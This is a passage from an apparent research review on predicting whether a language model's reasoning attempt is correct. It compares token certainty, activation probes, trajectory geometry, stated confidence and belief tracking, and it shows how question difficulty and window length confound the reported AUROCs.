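The models in the within-question tests have at most 8 billion parameters, and several are distilled from larger ones. Larger models may contain more information about their own attempts, or their remaining failures may be harder to predict. All the questions are mathematical except for the two sets of logic puzzles. Bulut's result on science questions concerns only the yardstick, not a probe.

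None of these studies repeated Zhang and colleagues' tests on intermediate answers. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-question test would greatly lower Zhang and colleagues' AUROCs. Some drop seems likely, since they pooled answers to different questions. But their probe reads the activations after the model has stated an answer, and He and colleagues' ordinary probe still had a within-question AUROC of at least 0.60 just before the answer in eleven of twelve cases. Chance performance after four tokens is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe can perform at an intermediate answer.

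### What a difficulty signal can still do

A score that describes only the question can't be used to choose between attempts, but it can still be used to allocate computation to the questions that will benefit most. The methods in the previous section that set the number of attempts or choose a model need only such a score, and Zhou and colleagues use certainty at the start of an attempt in the same way.

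In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses. They studied agents, which are language models that work through a task by taking actions and reading the results. Most of the tasks were software problems. They used records of repeated runs to simulate a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks an agent would solve within it.

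With a budget of two million tokens for 500 tasks, an agent that attempted the tasks in order solved 53. An agent that started with the tasks with the highest estimated success per token, based on another model's success rates, solved 167. Using the agent's own true success rates would have raised this only to 173. The comparison somewhat favors ranking the tasks, since the ranking used the agent's actual average cost on each task, which nobody would know in advance.

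Stopping runs that looked likely to fail was much less useful than choosing tasks by difficulty. In a test with a different agent, the agent solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks when a monitor decided after five turns whether to stop each run. Combining the monitor with difficulty-based task selection made no measurable difference compared with selection alone. Monitors at this stage had within-task AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, so they were almost as likely to stop a run that would succeed as one that would fail. In the simulation, stopping runs helped only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million.

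Those thresholds depend on the tasks and the budget, so they don't transfer directly to mathematics questions. Still, even a rough difficulty estimate can save a lot of compute, while a score has to be very accurate before it is safe to use it to abandon an attempt.

### Running the two controls

A question-only baseline shows how much of a pooled result could be due to question difficulty. Comparing several attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant. The baseline takes less compute and works with existing data, but the comparison separates a hard question from a failed attempt more directly.

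#### A question-only baseline

1. Collect everything known before the reasoning starts: the question's text, length and topic, any difficulty rating, and which model is answering. The activations at the end of the question make a stronger baseline than the text alone.
2. Train a classifier on these features with the same gold answers and the same division of questions as the probe.
3. Train a second classifier on the features and the probe's score together, and compare the two AUROCs on new questions.
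4. Compute the interval for the difference by resampling whole questions, because attempts at the same question are not independent.

The comparison in step 3 matters because a probe alone can beat the baseline just by measuring difficulty more accurately, or score below it and still add new information. Kirin found that activations from just before the final answer raised AUROC by 0.095 over a baseline of length and token confidence on 599 puzzles. When he added the lengths of the required proof and the prompt to the baseline, the gain fell to 0.032, with an interval that included zero. On an earlier set of 680 puzzles, the same change hardly reduced the gain.

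When attempts come from more than one model, the analysis also needs to account for which model made each attempt. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gives every task the same difficulty, so that only the agents' abilities differ, and still gets a pooled AUC of 0.715.

No set of features captures difficulty completely, so a gain over the baseline may still come from difficulty that the baseline missed. Only repeated attempts at the same question can rule this out.

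#### Several attempts per question

1. Sample several attempts at each question from one model, with the same settings and some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Mark them, and keep the questions with both right and wrong attempts.
3. Put all the attempts at a question on the same side of the split between training and test data.
4. Compute AUROC separately for each question, then average.

The number of attempts determines how many questions survive step 2. If the pass rate is p and the model makes k attempts, the chance of getting both results is 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ:

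| Pass rate | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 65% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 10% | 28% |

Four attempts are enough for questions of medium difficulty, but they miss most of the questions that a strong model usually gets right. Bulut found his clearest signals on those questions.

The average in step 4 can weight every question equally or by its number of pairs. With 32 attempts, a question with 16 failures has 256 pairs and a question with one failure has 31. Pair weighting makes the formula for pooled AUROC exact and reduces noise, while equal weighting gives rare failures more influence. Both averages are worth reporting if they differ.

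To check whether an average is distinguishable from chance, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues shuffle the right and wrong labels among the attempts at each question and recompute it many times. With pair weighting, the standard deviation of the shuffled results is

√(Σcᵢwᵢ(cᵢ + wᵢ + 1)/12) / Σcᵢwᵢ.

For 50 questions with five right and five wrong attempts each, the average within-question AUROC has a standard error of 0.027 under chance, so an average below about 0.55 could easily be chance. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error.

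If a probe trained on pooled data scores near chance, a better-trained probe might still find a signal. Bulut subtracted each question's average activations before training, and He and colleagues trained on pairs. Both methods make it easier for the probe to learn about the attempt rather than the difficulty of the question. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) applies the subtraction to language models that don't write strictly from left to right. It also chooses the best layer using the same scores it reports, which inflates its results.

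A test of early prediction should cut traces after a fixed number of tokens, because a cut at 25% of the trace depends on the final length, which may itself predict failure. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt an existing monitor for agents, its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. The final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

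## How the signal changes with the length of reasoning examined

As the agent monitor's two results show, how researchers set the length can matter as much as the length itself. They do it in four ways, and each one changes something else too:

| Window | Usable while the model is writing? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| First n tokens | Yes | Which traces are long enough to include |
| Last n tokens | No | How much of the window is the answer |
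| First x% of the trace | No | The number of tokens, which differs between traces |
| Forced reasoning budget | Yes | The answer itself |

### What goes wrong with each window

With the first n tokens, short traces drop out as n grows. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at easy questions and ten at hard ones, and a score gives 1 to every easy attempt and 0 to every hard one. Most of the easy attempts finish early:

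| Tokens read | Easy attempts still running | Hard attempts still running | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 right, 1 wrong | 2 right, 8 wrong | 55% | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1 right, 1 wrong | 2 right, 8 wrong | 25% | 0.61 |
| 3,000 | None | 2 right, 8 wrong | 20% | 0.50 |

At 1,000 tokens, the 27 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt give 8 wins, 17 ties and 2 losses. AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.50 even though no attempt's score changes. A plot of these figures would make the signal appear to fade as the model reasons.

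Scoring short traces in full keeps them in the sample, but AUROC can then rise with n, the number of tokens examined, just because more traces have finished. For example, the "first 1,000 tokens" of a 600-token trace include its answer.

Measuring the same fraction of every trace keeps all traces in the sample, but the amount of text measured varies with trace length. The first 20% is 60 tokens of a 300-token trace and 2,000 tokens of a 10,000-token one, so any feature that depends on the number of tokens reveals the trace's full length.

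The last n tokens usually contain the answer. Measuring the signal there works for choosing among finished attempts, but it can't show that a method detects a mistake before the model gives its answer.

A forced token budget changes the trace, so a model may give a different answer after 500 tokens than after 3,000. If the extra reasoning corrects the mistakes the model was unsure about but leaves those it was confident about, AUROC can fall even though the model's confidence in every unchanged answer stays the same.

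### Token certainty at the start and at the end

Zhou and colleagues varied only the window, keeping the traces and gold answers fixed. They tested two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. Each model attempted all 258 questions 512 times, for a total of 660,480 responses averaging about 10,000 tokens each. The figures below use the logit gap, averaged over the window.

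Over the whole trace, the within-question AUROC was 0.615 and the cross-question C-index was 0.740. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the C-index ranks questions by their average score over hundreds of attempts, and averaging removes much of the noise. In a fairer comparison of single attempts, a right attempt outscored a wrong one 58.3% of the time when both answered the same question and 80.1% of the time when they answered different questions. (The first figure is below 0.615 because it weights questions by their number of pairs.) The pooled AUROC is 0.799, almost the same as the figure for different questions, because 99.05% of the pairs come from different questions.

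Part of the gap comes from questions that a model always or never solves. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong attempts, the C-index fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and the 95% interval for the difference between it and the within-question figure included zero.

#### How much of the trace each target needs

| Tokens in the window | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
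|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-index, first n tokens | 0.578 | 0.691 | 0.723 | 0.735 | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.742 |
| Within-question AUROC, last n tokens | 0.639 | 0.638 | 0.626 | 0.624 | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.611 |

The ranking of questions improves quickly and levels off at around 1,000 tokens, a tenth of an average response. The signal about the individual attempt is strongest in the shortest windows at the end, and adding earlier text dilutes it. These are the results for each model:

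| Model | C-index, first 1,000 | C-index, whole trace | Within-question, first 1,000 | Within-question, last 1,000 | Within-question, whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.709 | 0.764 | 0.505 | 0.683 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.758 | 0.502 | 0.652 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.721 | 0.776 | 0.489 | 0.675 | 0.656 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.568 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.701 | 0.668 | 0.491 | 0.584 | 0.529 |
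| Average | 0.723 | 0.740 | 0.500 | 0.626 | 0.615 |

For all five models, certainty in the first 1,000 tokens does not predict which attempt at a question will succeed. Certainty in the last 1,000 tokens also ranks questions well by difficulty, with a C-index of 0.731, so the difficulty signal is present throughout the trace rather than concentrated at the start.

The last 1,000 tokens have a small advantage over the whole trace, averaging 0.011 and appearing in only 9 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The advantage is larger for the two measures that do worst over the whole trace. Using the last 1,000 tokens raised the within-question AUROC from 0.532 to 0.589 for negative entropy and from 0.528 to 0.585 for the top token's log-probability.

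Fractions of the trace give a similar picture. The last 5% had the highest within-question AUROC, 0.651, and the last 20% had 0.617.

#### Whether the late signal is just the answer

Late windows work about as well without the final answer. When Zhou and colleagues removed the answer's tokens from the last 1,000, the within-question AUROC went from 0.626 to 0.628. The answer's tokens scored alone had an AUROC of 0.633, so the surrounding text contains much the same information.

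They also divided the summary, which the model writes after its reasoning, into quarters. The AUROC was 0.537 for the first quarter and 0.621 for the last. A summary often restates the method before the result, so the rise may reflect what the model is writing about rather than its position in the summary. Removing the answer also leaves in the sentences that lead up to it. The test therefore rules out the answer's own tokens as the only source of the signal, but not the possibility that the signal appears after the model has settled on an answer.

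### Sampling by the start, voting by the end

The two windows suggest a division of labour, which Zhou and colleagues tested with the following procedure:

1. Sample attempts at a question and average the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens of each.
2. Stop when 32 attempts have exceeded a threshold, or after 256 attempts in total. Each model has its own threshold, set on a separate mathematics competition.
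3. Rank all the attempts with a readable answer by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens, including those below the threshold.
4. Give the least certain attempt one vote, the next two votes, and so on, and choose the answer with the most votes.

Questions on which the model starts confidently reach the target after about 32 attempts, and others receive more. The comparison is with a majority vote over 256 attempts at every question:

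| Model | Majority vote, 256 attempts | Early sampling and late voting | Share of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.43% | 76.33% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.63% | 81.75% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 62.11% | 63.80% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 91.39% | 90.86% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.98% | 84.96% | 21.4% |
| Average | 78.71% | 79.54% | 17.6% |

Accuracy rose for three models, stayed the same for GPT-OSS-20B and fell for Gemma 4-26B. The last two also had the weakest within-question signal near the end of the trace.

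Most of the token saving comes from making fewer attempts. A majority vote over a fixed 32 attempts scored 78.27% with 12.5% of the tokens. Early sampling with a plain majority vote scored 78.44% with 17.6% of the tokens, so choosing where to use the extra tokens added 0.17 points. The late vote added another 1.10 points. The published comparison doesn't include a fixed 32 attempts with the late vote, which might come close to the full method's accuracy with fewer tokens.

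Most of the accuracy gain comes from weighting the votes, and reading only the end of the trace adds a little more. With 256 attempts, accuracy was 78.71% with unweighted votes, 79.45% with weights from the whole trace, and 79.71% with weights from the last 500 tokens.

Another weakness of the sampling rule is that it gives the most attempts to questions with unpromising starts, including some the model can hardly ever solve. For the two Gemma models, about 13% of runs reached the limit of 256 attempts.

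### The path of the activations

Token certainty needs no training, but Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* that a classifier trained on activations can do well much earlier in the reasoning. They treat the activations at successive tokens as points on a path and describe the path with a few geometric features.

They chose 86 MATH problems, 43 from the easiest level and 43 from the hardest, and sampled three responses to each from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They read one layer, three-quarters of the way through the network, and reduced each point to the 15 directions in which the training data varied most. The features are the path's average position, its spread, its first and last points, its average movement per token, and the mean and variation of its speed. A logistic regression then predicts whether the response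 is right. The last column below is derived from each model's accuracy on the easy and hard problems, and shows the AUROC of a score that knows only which half a problem came from:

| Model | First 64 tokens | First 20% | Whole response | Easy or hard label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1.5B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 7B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The curves are almost flat. For the smallest model, reading the whole response is no better than reading 64 tokens.

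The 64-token column avoids two of the problems. Every response was at least that long, so none dropped out, and every window had the same number of tokens. In the 20% column, longer responses have longer windows, which can affect the measures. For example, the average movement per token is the distance between the first and last points divided by the number of steps, so it depends partly on response length. Since the results at 64 tokens are similar, length can't be the main source of the early signal.

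Question difficulty remains a likely source of the signal. Masoomi and colleagues tested the classifier only on questions it hadn't seen in training, but it could still detect that a new question looks easy. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the easy or hard label alone predicts better than the features in both early windows and nearly as well at the end. The features beat the label for the other two models, but this could be because they measure difficulty more finely, since difficulty also varies between topics and individual problems. Only a comparison of right and wrong answers to the same question could settle this. With three responses per question, most questions had all right or all wrong answers, and the researchers treat their per-question figures as descriptive only.

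They compared their features with the chain-of-embedding scores of Wang and colleagues, which require no training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the better of the two chain-of-embedding scores rose from 0.56 at 20% of the response to 0.76 at the end, while the trained features rose from 0.90 to 0.91. Chain-of-embedding was designed for complete responses, so it is at a disadvantage early on. Training on gold answers may also let a classifier detect difficulty from the first few tokens, which a fixed formula cannot learn to do.

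#### A measure of difficulty that grows with length

Masoomi and colleagues also used the path's effective dimension to predict whether a problem came from the easy or the hard level. Effective dimension is the smallest number of directions that together account for a chosen share of the path's variance. At a 95% share, it averaged 155 on easy problems and 285 on hard ones for the 7-billion-parameter model. Across the three models, the AUROC for telling the two levels apart was between 0.90 and 0.96 with the whole response, and between 0.91 and 0.95 with the first 20%.

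Length could explain much of this difference, because harder problems usually get longer responses. A path with m points can vary in at most m − 1 directions, so the effective dimension is at most 59 for the first 20% of a 300-token response and at most 199 for the first 20% of a 1,000-token response. The difference remained without the responses that hit the 1,200-token limit, but the rest can still differ in length. Computing the dimension over the same number of tokens for every response would be a better test.

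### Stated confidence under a forced budget

Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. As *CALIBER* (2026) makes explicit, the model's reply can only be about the question before it starts reasoning, but should be about its specific answer once it has given one.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how long a model reasoned before it gave an answer and then stated its confidence. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 270 trivia, exam and mathematics questions. When the model reached its reasoning budget, they ended the reasoning and had it write an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. If it tried to stop sooner, they added "Wait," to make it continue.

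| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 39% | 0.56 |
| All | 200 tokens | 55% | 0.72 |
| Fact retrieval | None | 51% | 0.66 |
| Fact retrieval | 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | None | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

AUROC for all questions reached 0.80 within 500 tokens and 0.85 at about 3,400. The fact-retrieval rows are the most convincing. Accuracy hardly changed there, so the gain in AUROC can't come from a large change in the number of right answers, as it could in mathematics, where accuracy doubled.

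The scores remained badly calibrated. Average confidence was about 95% for right answers and about 80% for wrong ones, so a user who took 80% at face value would still trust most of the wrong answers.

Semantic entropy over ten answers given without reasoning had an AUROC of 0.88 and used about as many tokens as the 200-token budget. However, it predicted the correctness of a different set of answers, only 37% of which were right. Someone who needs good answers as well as good scores may prefer to use reasoning.

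#### Where the confidence comes from

Podolak and Verma gave the reasoning traces to GPT-4o-mini and asked which answer each trace would lead to. The entropy of GPT-4o-mini's predictions identified mistakes almost as well as the first model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.841 compared with 0.851 at the longest reasoning budget. They conclude that the first model has no internal estimate of its uncertainty to report, and has to write out alternatives before it can judge how sure it is.

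The first half of that conclusion goes too far. The experiment supports the narrower claim that this model's stated confidence became useful only after it had reasoned. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often disagreed about particular questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found, in different models, that activations before the answer predicted success on trivia much better than stated confidence did. This shows that a model's network can contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

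Length may not be the only cause. The model was instructed to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and each added "Wait," was a cue to reconsider. An uninterrupted argument with the same number of tokens might have had less effect.

#### Longer reasoning with worse calibration

Other studies report the opposite trend. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made calibration worse. Accuracy was 48.7% for reasoning models and 89.3% for a model that could search for evidence, which suggests that the reasoning models lacked facts that longer reasoning could not supply.

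*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning setting. From the low to the high setting, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. When every answer is wrong, expected calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that this happens because longer reasoning makes the argument more self-consistent, which raises the model's confidence. It sets reasoning budgets through prompt instructions, which influence the length of the reasoning but don't strictly control it.

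Separating ranking from calibration resolves some of the conflict. If confidence rises by 7 points for wrong answers and 15 for right ones, calibration on the wrong answers gets worse while AUROC can improve. But the findings on wrong answers still conflict, since Podolak and Verma found that confidence in them fell and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* found that it rose. One study started with no reasoning and the other with a low reasoning setting. A little reasoning may make a model doubt its wrong answers, and further reasoning may then reduce that doubt, but nobody has tested both ranges on the same model and questions.

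### A running belief in success

The methods so far score a window as a whole. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, instead keep a probability of success and update it as the trace grows. They assume that a trace is in either a high-reliability or a low-reliability state and can move between them. Each update has two steps:

1. Allow for a change of state since the last update.
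2. Multiply the probability of each state by how often the new observation occurs in that state, and rescale so that the two add up to 1.

Suppose the belief in the high state is 0.60 and the chance of switching is 10% in either direction. The first step gives 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.58. The model then writes a self-correction, which occurs in 20% of prefixes in the high state and 40% in the low one. The new belief is

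(0.58 × 0.2)/(0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.4) = 0.41.

The observation can be a confidence score, a phrase in the text, or a cluster of similar activations. The method learns the frequencies from questions with gold answers. It labels every prefix with the final result of its trace, so a sound first step in a failed attempt counts as evidence of failure. It also treats successive observations as independent once the state is known, but each prefix contains the previous one, so the tracker can count the same evidence several times. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the model as a practical approximation.

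On 134 of the hardest MATH problems, with four attempts each by a 7-billion-parameter model, the tracker improved steadily:

| Share of the trace read | 5% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.586 | 0.733 | 0.786 |

The raw confidence score at the end had an AUROC of only 0.503. All the problems come from one difficulty level, so the tracker has less variation in difficulty to detect early. This may explain why it starts at chance, while Masoomi and colleagues' features start above 0.8. The AUROC still pools different problems, and the last cut can include the answer.

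#### Strong baselines

Counting tokens takes a monitor almost no compute, and across questions, a trace that has already run long often fails. Song and colleagues therefore compared the tracker with simple summaries of the confidence score and with a classifier that also used length. On the hardest MATH problems, the version of the tracker that uses phrases in the text beat the best of these baselines by 0.110. It beat a stronger classifier, given the scores, length and phrase markers from the same prefix, by 0.069.

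The tracker lost its lead in other settings. On AIME 2025 with a 14-billion-parameter model, every version of the tracker was worse than the best baseline, by 0.004 to 0.107. With Qwen3-14B on the hardest MATH problems, every version was also slightly worse. In these settings, the length and scores already contained whatever information the tracker used to rank attempts.

The probabilities improved more reliably than the ranking. On AIME, the version that used only the confidence score had a Brier score 0.182 lower than that of a moving average of the same signal, but it ranked attempts worse than the best baseline did.

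On RIMO-N, a set of olympiad problems, using the belief to stop attempts at thresholds chosen in advance would have saved about half of the computation spent on wrong attempts. It would also have stopped 45% to 51% of the right ones.

### The pattern by target and method

The table puts these results beside the within-question tests by Bulut and by He and colleagues. All figures are AUROCs except in the first row, which gives the C-index:

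| Target | Method | Early | Late or complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which questions the model tends to get right | Token certainty | 0.72 (first 1,000 tokens) | 0.74 |
| Which attempt at a question is right | Token certainty | 0.50 (first 1,000 tokens) | 0.63 |
| Which attempt at a question is right | Linear probes | 0.50 (4 tokens), 0.51 to 0.55 (15%) | 0.48 to 0.92 |
| Right answers, pooled | Path of the activations | 0.80 to 0.88 (64 tokens) | 0.85 to 0.90 |
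| Right answers, pooled | Stated confidence | 0.56 (no reasoning) | 0.85 |
| Right answers, pooled | Running belief, hardest MATH problems | 0.50 (5%) | 0.79 |

Where researchers measured the question and the attempt separately, information about the question was available early in the reasoning, and information about the attempt appeared mostly near the end. In the rows that pool the two, the pattern depends more on the method. A trained classifier can detect difficulty almost at once, so its curve starts high and has little room to rise. The curve for stated confidence starts low because stated confidence doesn't reflect information that the model's activations may already contain.

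Commitment follows a different schedule from either target, since forced answers to recall questions often settle before any reasoning.

Several results don't fit this pattern. For Gemma 4-26B, the last 1,000 tokens were worse than the whole trace for choosing between attempts. When Zhou and colleagues excluded questions the model always or never solved, its certainty ranked the remaining questions no better than chance (C-index 0.498). For GPT-OSS-20B, the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions better than the whole trace. On RIMO-N, the running belief based on confidence scores stayed weak or declined as the trace went on.

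Lee and colleagues' text classifiers performed above chance when given a tenth of the trace, though perhaps because they recognised which traces came from the stronger models. In Bulut's two clearest exceptions, a probe could separate right attempts from wrong ones after four tokens, which is harder to dismiss.
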